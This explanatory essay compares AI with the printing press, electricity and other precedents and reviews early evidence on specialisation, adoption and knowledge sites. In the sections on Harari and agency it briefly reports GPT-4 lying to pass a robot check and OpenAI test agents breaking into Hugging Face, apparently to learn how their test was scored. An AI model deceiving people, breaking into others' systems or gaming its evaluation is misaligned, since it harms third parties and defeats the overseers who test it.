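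The parable's point is that a reference class chosen for a surface likeness proves nothing. Yudkowsky's later essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* makes the same point directly. One commenter had put belief in a singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. Hanson put the singularity in the class of growth transitions and found it fairly likely. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". The outside view can't settle the disagreement because it contains no rule for choosing between the classes. He thought the method worked when a forecaster had a dozen past cases that differed from the new one no more than they differed from one another.

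Hanson's own views show how a forecast can depend on which past cases are used for comparison. Past growth transitions suggested huge change within about a century. But AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, once summarised him as expecting human-level AI to take at least a century, partly because the AI boom of the time looked like earlier booms. These forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since something other than AI could start a new growth mode, but they could give readers very different expectations about AI, each supported by past cases.

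On the evidence, Yudkowsky is right about what the experiments support. They concern railways, curricula and disputes, while the four growth transitions are few and not much alike. Hanson is right that the alternative also has a weakness, because someone who rejects all reference classes has to rely on a detailed causal story about an event nobody has seen. That kind of reasoning misled the curriculum team.

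Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" does harm because people have stretched it far beyond reference class forecasting. They also use it for analogy, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, correction for bias and even a general suspicion of strange ideas, and the good record of reference class forecasting makes all of these seem more credible. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method being used. He also quotes someone who claimed that because nobody has ever seen AGI take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many such events to study.

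Some readers replied that the distinction still helped them and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term. *Model combination and adjustment* prompted a smaller change, which was to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Either change of wording would improve forecasts based on the printing press. "An analogy with one case" describes most of them more accurately than "the outside view", and it does not imply that research on railways supports them.

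### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection than the shortage of cases. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow. A predictor, he reasoned, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, cannot work out its own future results before it reaches them. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this by pointing out that someone in the Stone Age who predicted the invention of the wheel and explained what a wheel was would already have invented it.

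Popper's argument applies especially to knowledge technologies, because they are new knowledge and also speed up the search for more. A scribe in 1440 could not have forecast Reinhold's astronomical tables without doing much of Reinhold's work. But the argument rules out only advance knowledge of a discovery's content. It does not rule out a coarse forecast, such as a 7% or 63% chance that a century will bring some transforming knowledge technology, because such a forecast does not describe the technology. The estimate may still be bad for other reasons.

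Popper also said that his argument left social scientists free to test theories with conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The conditional version of Durkheim's claim about competition and specialisation is a forecast of this kind. It assumes that the technology exists, so the forecaster doesn't have to invent it first.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends, in the same book, is a stronger objection to forecasts like Hanson's. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, but a trend lasts only as long as the particular circumstances behind it, and people who extrapolate trends often forget to ask what those circumstances are. World product grew a hundred times faster after each transition in the series, but the series alone doesn't show why, so it gives no reason to expect the next transition to follow the same rule. A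 forecaster who knew the cause could check whether it still operates.

Forecasts that Popper's argument doesn't rule out have other problems. Dewar's largest conclusions were general enough to avoid the argument, but too vague for anyone to grade. Conditional forecasts are easier to test, but someone still has to estimate whether the condition will hold, and that may depend on future discoveries. For example, such discoveries may determine whether people need special skill to use a language model well or the model supplies that skill itself.

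## How is AI like the printing press, and how is it different?

The usual argument for comparing AI to the printing press is that both technologies spread openly. Other people could copy Gutenberg's design and improve it. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) notes that within half a century every major European city had presses, and that they had produced more books than scribes had in the previous thousand years. By one 2024 estimate, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, already hosted more than 8,000 open-source generative models. The commentary concludes that governments can't control such a technology directly and should regulate its effects instead. Pope Leo X tried a cruder version of such regulation in 1515, when he forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval.

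Two technologies can spread in the same way but do very different things with knowledge. Most of the serious disagreement about comparing AI to the printing press is over what AI does once people have it.

### Summaries of what other people know

Farrell and colleagues group large models with print because both let people use what others have already worked out. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants whose letters are in its training text, and of the workers who rated its answers. Like a library, the model can be useful in this way without being intelligent.

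Large models also resemble markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information as well as passing it on. A baker can respond to a rise in the price of flour without knowing about the bad harvest and foreign buyers behind it, because the price condenses them into one number. Election results and gross domestic product are similar summaries. Such summaries are lossy, meaning that they leave out information that nobody can recover from them. Before 2008, central banks watched a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the financial crisis was building up. A language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of writing, but unlike a price, it can rework what it summarises, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

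Farrell and his co-authors draw two expectations from this family of technologies. The first is that the conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it should become sharper. Writers and publishers need each other, but each benefits when the other charges less, and a few companies now own the largest models, which process nearly everything at once. The second expectation concerns the institutions that limit harm. Editors, peer review and libel law did this for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators did it for markets. People inside and outside each trade worked over long periods to establish them, which supports Johns's view of how printed books became reliable more than Eisenstein's.

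### Coarse-graining and the singularity

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have since developed the social half of this argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They build it around coarse-grainings, which are summaries that keep a few important features of something complicated and drop the rest. Macaques make one when they exchange signals of submission. The signals record roughly who would beat whom in a fight, so each animal can decide when to back down without remembering every past encounter. People in a village can keep track of one another by gossip, but a country of millions needs impersonal summaries, such as prices, census categories and votes, to make its people manageable.

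Every coarse-graining leaves something out, and the omissions help some people at the expense of others. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century Chicago became the centre of a national grain market by sorting grain into a few broad grades, so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, learned to mix grain of different grades. Suppose a grade allowed up to 5% dirt. An owner could buy one load with 1% dirt and another, more cheaply, with 9%, mix them in equal amounts and sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers believed the system was robbing them but found it hard to explain how.

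Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble from AI. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, so the models do worse on rare cases, often without any sign of it. If an agency invites the public to comment on a proposed rule, a language model can sort thousands of replies into themes, but it is much worse at noticing the one reply that raises a problem nobody had thought of. Agencies ask for comments in large part to find such replies. The people whose cases the model overlooks may find it as hard as the Chicago farmers did to say what went wrong, because even its developers can't fully describe what it leaves out.

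Farrell and Shalizi are cautious about who would gain power if bureaucracies used language models. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the provincial officials learned to manipulate those figures. If senior officials turned to reports written by language models, provincial officials could still influence the documents that the models summarise. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using such models will be less controllable than either critics or enthusiasts suppose.

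They also reject the idea that AI is leading to a singularity. The novelist Vernor Vinge forecast in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Farrell and Shalizi reply that the singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi first made the case in 2010, in a passage that Farrell quotes at length in his Programmable Mutter post *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Industrial technology grew exponentially but too unpredictably to extrapolate, and it transformed how people lived, thought and organised themselves. It also came with the market and modern bureaucracy, which are vast, inhuman systems of calculation. Shalizi thought that this singularity was over by 1918. Farrell thinks it is still going on, with mechanised factories, electricity, computers and AI as successive steps.

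The claim that AI is another stage in a long transformation is reasonable as history, and it agrees with Muehlhauser's chart, on which the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other. But it is little help to a forecaster, because it doesn't establish how large this stage will be, and Farrell and Shalizi say that nobody can predict the consequences. They suggest asking what each new use of AI leaves out and who benefits from the omission. Their approach also depends on the claim that today's large models are not on the way to becoming self-motivated agents.

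### What a press could not do

Yuval Noah Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay on his book *Nexus* (2024), calls AI an agent and not a tool. He writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book, while AI can do both. According to SuperSummary, a chapter of *Nexus* contrasts computers with clay tablets, presses and radios, which only stored or spread what people had made. *When AI decides* (2026), in The News, reports that Harari told an audience at Davos in January that AI was a knife that could decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

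If Harari is right that AI can act on its own, printing is a much weaker precedent for it. In every mechanism that Eisenstein, Dittmar or Rubin proposed, people wrote the texts, decided to print them, read them and acted on them. An AI system might do any or all of these things, and no earlier knowledge technology shows what would follow.

Critics think Harari's argument mistakes an interface for a mind. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls his view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Farrell and his co-authors think it is attractive because storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters, and people readily treat markets and states as if they had intentions. A chatbot that says "I" belongs to this old tradition. In their account, an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, revises its beliefs about it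 and sets itself new goals, while a language model only samples from patterns in text. They accept that an artificial system might one day do what an agent does, but in March 2025 they thought all AI systems were very far from it.

Harari's evidence does not settle the matter. Australian Book Review describes two of his examples: the unprecedented strategy of the program that beat the world champion at Go, and a lie that the language model GPT-4 told to get past a website's check for robots. People had fixed the rules of Go and what counted as winning, and researchers had given GPT-4 its task as part of a safety test. In both cases, a machine found an unexpected way to reach a goal that people had set.

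Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent here is a language model running in software that lets it take actions, such as executing code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test scored them. People had again supplied the goal, but they had not chosen the means. Farrell and his co-authors had written that language models were no more like agents than library card catalogues were. That was a defensible description of a chatbot that only answers questions, but it does not fit agents that can break into another company's systems.

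The incident doesn't show that AI systems have purposes of their own, but forecasters can leave that question open. They need to know whether a system can cause effects without a person choosing each step, and in this respect AI already differs from print. It differs less from markets and bureaucracies, which regularly produce results that nobody intended, so Farrell and Shalizi's comparison fits the new evidence better than a comparison with the press does.

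### AI that helps to build AI

Printing helped to improve itself slowly, and only through human readers. Even after full instructions for making type appeared in 1540, a type founder still had to read them and cast the metal. In 2026, AI companies reported that their models were contributing more directly to AI development. An Anthropic researcher told *TIME* that AI was already improving itself in a broad sense, and the magazine reported that the company's model Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code used in developing future models. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* also reports OpenAI's claim that one of its models had helped to build itself.

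The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

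Several facts in the same account limit what these figures mean. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, however much or little the agent produces. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and staff still set priorities and judged results. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

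When AI speeds up only one part of a research project, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55 of its original time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the other half too, and some of that half is spent waiting for experiments that need scarce computing power.

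AI can now do part of the work of improving AI, which no press could do for presses. OpenAI's report describes a process that still involves people, however, and the company says it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely. A forecaster who uses print as the precedent has to assume that the technology will stay roughly constant while society adjusts to it. That is a poor assumption about AI, although it was fair for the press, which printers in 1600 would have had little trouble recognising as Gutenberg's.

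### The argument from electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They call AI "normal" because they think people can understand and govern it as they have other powerful technologies, without treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan says transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

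Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as their model for AI. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws change to make the most of it. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of the limits on the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although its drawbacks are obvious.

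Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the deployment of a new capability from its diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix, Spotify or Facebook, because those services faced limits on their early growth. Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and social networks are useful only once other people join. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. That slowdown did not last, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But the distinction still holds, since almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

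Narayanan and Kapoor also have some evidence that social effects are harder to forecast than the technology itself. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay on what the world would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about AI systems "eerily accurate", but his predictions about their effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded in a debate with one of the two. This is a single case, but Dewar similarly foresaw something like Wikipedia and could not say what the internet would do to institutions.

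Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* think electricity is the wrong precedent. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve one another until they exceed human abilities within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brainwork too. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can differ in kind from earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually, at least at first.

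The logic of the last objection is correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted a related one. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain that their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs and the economy but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adapt. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on how well society prepares its defences.

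Self-improvement is the other weak point. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the main obstacles are outside AI systems, in regulation, habits and organisations, so an AI that redesigned itself would still face them. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to such a system, but admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if one appeared. OpenAI's report a year later does not describe such a system, but it makes their belief that one is far off less secure. By May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues saw mounting evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They remained wary of the companies' demonstrations. Google had announced that agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, but it did not release the prompt, which was many thousands of lines long.

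### Comparing one use at a time

These writers disagree partly because they compare whole technologies, and each picks the property that suits their argument. Qadri and colleagues propose comparing one use at a time by asking three questions: what human activity the technology intervenes in (the site), what principle it uses to organise that activity (the governing logic), and what machinery carries out that principle (the technical mechanism).

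The telegraph's effects depended on where it was used. In newspapers, it cut the time between an event and its report, and encouraged short factual dispatches without context. In commodity trading, it made modern financial speculation possible. Anyone who compares AI to the telegraph has to specify which of these effects they mean. Two technologies can also share a logic but use different machinery. A library's card catalogue and a web search engine both point the user to a source, one with cards and the other with software.

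Qadri et al. apply the method to two areas, beginning with how people find information. An index points the reader to a page with an author, a publisher and a date. A language model instead uses what they call inference. It composes a probable answer from patterns in the whole of its training text, and the user cannot distinguish the separate sources in that answer.

They expect three losses from this. People lose track of where a claim came from, and they no longer stumble on neighbouring books or articles. They also lose context, since a sentence from a scientific journal and one from a chat forum can reappear in the same smooth prose. Someone searching an index had to choose between results and judge their credibility, whereas a chatbot user receives a finished answer.

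Some AI systems now search for documents before they answer and then cite them. Qadri and her co-authors think this reduces the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim comes from, but does not remove it, because the user still reads the model's rewritten version of what it found. They therefore consider the loss structural rather than contingent. The proposed remedies would change how these systems work. Developers could restrict a model to passages it has retrieved, or use it only to query a fixed database that somebody can audit.

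Their second site is the synthesis of knowledge, which in an encyclopedia is governed by editorial authority. Denis Diderot, who edited the French *Encyclopédie* in the eighteenth century, decided what to include and how to present it, and readers could see his decisions and attack them. Readers could also tell from the signature on an entry whom to trust and whom to blame. A language model produces a statement because it is a probable pattern in the training text, adjusted by human workers' ratings and by later filters. The result resembles consensus, but nobody has deliberated to reach it. The model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, yet each user sees a single confident reply, with no sign of which views were common in the training text and which were marginal.

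The method is more precise than a general comparison with print, but structural and contingent consequences are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Farrell and Shalizi note that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace an answer back to individual sources, a technique that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere demonstrated in 2023. If so, whether an answer's sources are lost depends partly on who has access and who pays for the tracing. Users can also ask a chatbot to set out the rival positions on a question, so the appearance of consensus is partly a default that they can change. Qadri and her colleagues concede the general point when they ask whether the opacity of these systems is inevitable or results from decisions not to publish training data or not to invest in understanding how models work internally.

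The printing press changed how texts were copied, while language models mainly change how people find, summarise and compose them. Copying was already almost free before chatbots existed. Closer precedents for language models are the index, the encyclopedia and perhaps the clerk.

### Print and AI side by side

The table compares the printing press and AI on six properties and lists the forecasts that depend on each. The print figures come from Dittmar, except those for the number of books, which come from the Daily Maverick column.

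| Property | Print in Europe | AI | Forecasts that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes cheaper | Copies of a text: book prices fell by two-thirds by 1500 | Summarising, translating and composing text, and part of the work of programming | Which occupations lose work, and whether people specialise |
| Whether outputs are fixed | Mostly: readers in different towns had nearly the same text | Mostly not: the same question can bring different answers | Whether people gain a common reference that they can correct |
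| Who controls production | Anyone with money and skill, in many rival states | A few companies for the most capable models; many developers for open ones | Whether established authorities lose power |
| Speed of adoption | Presses in 205 cities and about 20 million books in fifty years | 100 million users of ChatGPT in two months, and 800 million a week within three years | How soon effects appear |
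| Capacity to act | None | Agents carry out long tasks and sometimes take steps nobody asked for | Misuse, accidents and loss of control |
| Capacity to improve itself | Only through human readers | Does part of AI research under human direction | How fast the technology itself will change |

The row on fixed outputs matters for the most popular forecast, that AI will set off a new Scientific Revolution. The scholars Eisenstein describes made progress by comparing and correcting texts that stayed the same. If a chatbot gives two people different answers, they have no common text to correct. AI might still speed up science in other ways, such as running experiments or checking proofs, but the evidence for the forecast would then have to come from those activities, not from the sixteenth century. The exception is a model that developers release for anyone to download. It is as fixed as a printed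 edition, and a laboratory in another country can run exactly the same one, although nobody can read it as they would a book.

Control of production matters most for claims that AI will break up existing authority, as the press helped to break up the Western Church. Reformers could rely on printers in other jurisdictions, and no single ruler could silence them all. Whether dissenters will have an equivalent with AI depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralised economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of big ones. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rival developers, and especially rival states, can match the most advanced systems within months. That would favour dispersal, but it would also make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities out of anyone's hands.

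Which places gain also depends on what becomes cheaper and how easily it can be moved. The cities Dittmar studied could benefit from having their own presses partly because books were heavy and expensive to transport. A chatbot's answer costs almost nothing to send, so there is little reason to expect towns near a data centre to gain a similar advantage. Any local advantage is more likely to come from the skills and organisations of the people using AI, and the workplace findings are the place to look for evidence of it.

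AI's fast adoption affects only the timing of a forecast, and only in part, because the user figures measure deployment, and print's larger effects came after people had changed their habits and institutions to suit it. Print has almost nothing comparable to the abilities in the two rows on acting and self-improvement. For risks that depend on those abilities, a forecaster could look instead at bureaucracies and markets, which already act without any one person directing them, or at the record of AI systems themselves.

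## Does the early evidence on AI match what the analogies predict?

ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, so researchers have had almost four years to look for the social effects that the analogies predict. If AI has the effect that Durkheim attributed to better communication, people should be specialising more. If it spreads as electric power did, organisations should adopt it long before they reorganise around it. If it affects today's authorities as printing affected the Western Church, the institutions people rely on for knowledge should be losing control of that knowledge.

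### One person doing two jobs

Durkheim's mechanism starts with contact between competitors. AI may increase that contact, but it may also let one person do work that used to take several specialists. The best experiment on this second possibility took place between May and July 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. New products there usually begin with a researcher, who knows what is technically possible, and a commercial colleague, who knows what will sell. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could stand in for one of them.

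*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which employees spent a day in an online workshop, working on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one colleague from the other function, and with or without a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Expert evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or under which conditions. The 2025 working paper analysed 776 people, and the later journal version analysed 791.

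| Condition | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.37 standard deviations here means a score about 9.6% higher. On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people working together without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI barely changed the average.

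AI also weakened the boundary between the two professions. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. When both groups used AI, evaluators rated their proposals as about equally technical. AI helped employees who seldom worked on new products too, and those working alone with it did about as well as teams that included someone experienced.

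Dell'Acqua and colleagues roughly estimated how much of the gain came from AI replacing a colleague. AI raised quality by 0.37 for people working alone but by only about 0.15 for pairs. Pairs already had a colleague, so their gain probably came from help with the work itself. Such help would then account for about 40% of the solo gain, and the other 60% may be what a colleague would have supplied. The researchers call this split indicative because pairs and individuals used the chatbot differently.

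A human colleague still had some advantages. Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth, although their lead over pairs without AI was not statistically significant. Each person or pair drew up five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for those using AI. The researchers suggest that a chatbot tends to approve of its user's ideas, while a colleague may object.

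The random assignment makes this strong evidence that AI can substitute for a specialist on such a task. But the task lasted one day at one company, and most of the pairs were strangers. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and four of the company's employees co-wrote the paper. Above all, the experiment could not show whether the company would later merge the two jobs.

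### What workers and scientists do outside the experiment

OpenAI has evidence of what people use ChatGPT for at work. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) classified more than 800,000 work messages from American users in eight fields, including law, design and sales, by comparing them with a US government database of each occupation's tasks. About 61.5% concerned generic work such as writing emails, 21.8% the user's own occupation, and 16.8% someone else's. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks. That share was 77% among customer service staff and 75% among designers.

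These figures show that workers try tasks outside their occupation, but not that they do so more than before. Marketers made spreadsheets long before ChatGPT, and the study has no earlier period to compare with. Asking for help with a contract is also different from taking over the lawyer's job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a survey by economists, warns that studies of chat records tend to count too many messages as generic. If that happened here, the 43.5% could be too high or too low. Chin and Richmond leave open whether these habits will permanently change people's job responsibilities.

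Science offers longer records, because papers list their authors. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades as research became more specialised. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) compared the trend before and after ChatGPT's release in 26 fields. The decline slowed or reversed by a statistically significant amount in 22 of them, and in 11 the share began to rise. The trend barely changed in chemistry and physics, which depend on laboratories and large instruments, but it changed considerably in computer science, psychology and mathematics, where more of a co-author's work is writing, coding or statistics.

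Publication takes time, so papers from early 2023 were mostly written before ChatGPT existed, and the reversal in solo authorship cannot be dated exactly. The reversal is largest among preprints, which appear soonest. In journals and other outlets that Matsui could observe throughout the period, solo authorship kept falling, though much more slowly. These patterns make an effect of AI plausible but suggest that changes in which outlets the database covers exaggerate the reversal.

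A researcher who writes alone takes on tasks that co-authors used to do, and so specialises less in particular steps of research. But the solo authors also covered a range of subjects about 23% narrower than researchers who published with others, and stayed close to the topics of their earlier joint work, so if anything they specialised more by subject. Forecasters who predict that AI will increase or reduce specialisation need to specify whether they mean specialisation in tasks or in subjects.

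Among papers that still have several authors, the evidence suggests that authors are specialising more. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, which include statements of what each author did. They grouped these contributions into six kinds of work, such as developing the idea, handling data and writing. After 2022, authors took part in fewer kinds of work than the earlier trend implied and overlapped less with one another. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that AI lets each author finish a part without help, so the team can divide the paper more cleanly.

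Before statistical adjustment, however, the average number of kinds of work each author contributed to hardly changed, from 3.22 of six in 2018–2019 to 3.21 in 2024–2025. The finding therefore depends on the adjustment and on assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. ChatGPT also reached all research teams at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Other research on team size is also mixed. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites evidence that teams of non-native English speakers have shrunk, but also that AI-related resources have moved towards larger teams.

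Start-ups show a similar division between what one person can begin and what a team does best. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) counted 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software and other digital products. The yearly total rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches, and the solo share had risen most in categories that teams had dominated. But many solo products never received an update, and teams took a growing share of the top rankings.

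Individual success stories add little to this evidence because they don't show how often similar attempts fail. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a single programmer who, with AI, delivered five features in half the planned time at an established company. The paper also cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on software they knew well.

The evidence does not yet show whether AI deepens specialisation. For single tasks, it contradicts a simple forecast from Durkheim, since people with AI do work that used to need another specialist. But he was describing how a whole society divides its work, and these studies cover a workshop, a website, a chatbot's users and scientific authors. The most useful measure would be the number of distinct occupations per thousand employees in firms that adopt AI, tracked for several years and compared with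 similar firms that do not. An increase among the adopters relative to the other firms would support the forecast. Researchers would also need to count firms that open or close, because specialists may leave a company and sell the same service from outside.

### Why factories took forty years

The second prediction comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why computers had spread through American offices without an obvious rise in productivity. He pointed out that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. Commercial power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s, and David linked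 about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. Buildings had several storeys to keep the shafts short, and strong frames to hold them up. Narayanan and Kapoor take the change to separate motors for each machine as their model for AI. That change made the shafts unnecessary, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building.

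David explained why sensible factory owners waited to switch to electricity. A steam plant that still worked was cheap to keep, and to get the full benefit of electricity an owner had to scrap the building as well as the engine. Power from central stations was expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. The earliest gains went to fast-growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway. His account therefore predicts that change will be slow and that new organisations will change before old ones.

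### Adoption without much reorganisation

In August 2026, the US Census Bureau's survey showed 22% of firms using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question. The survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI. This early adoption is much faster than that of electric motors, although the figures for motors measure their share of factory power, not the share of firms using them. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026) discuss the survey figures.

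Using surveys of workers, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one worker in five used generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. In most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half the workers used it. Some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work, which suggests that AI use has come more often from workers' own decisions than from employers redesigning jobs.

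Large companies have gone further in adopting AI without a matching increase in profit. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures come from executives' own answers, and it is hard for anyone inside a company to isolate AI's effect on profit.

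AI has advanced furthest in software, where the gap is easier to measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases, the versions of a program that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release now takes about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). Some of the extra activity may have gone into better releases, but if so, downloads do not reflect the improvement. The findings are consistent with the many Product Hunt launches that nobody updated.

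The pattern in scientific teams also agrees with David's account. In Bianchini and Coroama's data, the change in the division of labor came mainly from newly formed teams. Teams whose members had all published together before kept closer to their old arrangements, much as factory owners kept their working steam plants. The comparison is between different teams because only 213 had published in the journal both before and after ChatGPT's release, too few to follow over time.

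So the data fit the prediction of delay, but they fit a rival explanation equally well. If AI were simply less useful to organisations than its sellers claim, the surveys of 2026 would also show wide use, little reorganisation and flat profits. David knew that electricity had eventually raised productivity, but nobody can yet know whether AI will do the same. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers will need to compare output per worker over the coming years between firms that have redesigned their work around AI and similar firms that have added it to their old routines. If David's account applies, the redesigned firms should pull steadily ahead. If no gap has opened after another five to ten years, delay will be a poor explanation.

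The speed at which people working alone responded to AI clearly does not match the analogies. Solo founders responded to ChatGPT within about a year and solo authors within about two, much faster than anything in the history of the electric factory. People who work alone do not have to persuade a manager, rewrite a contract or replace a building. Delay seems to depend on how many people have to change their arrangements together, so a forecast that gives AI a single timetable is likely to be wrong for some people.

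### Who has lost readers to chatbots?

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is the clearest case of a knowledge intermediary in decline. People had been asking fewer questions there since the mid-2010s, so AI did not cause all of the fall since 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, estimates the effect of ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, since early versions of ChatGPT were weak at mathematics.

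Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and readers' votes showed no clear change in the quality of the remaining posts. If ChatGPT had replaced only simple questions from beginners, the average quality should have risen. The comparison is good evidence that AI caused a large part of the early fall, but it doesn't show how much of the later decline AI caused, because users of the comparison sites gained access to capable models too.

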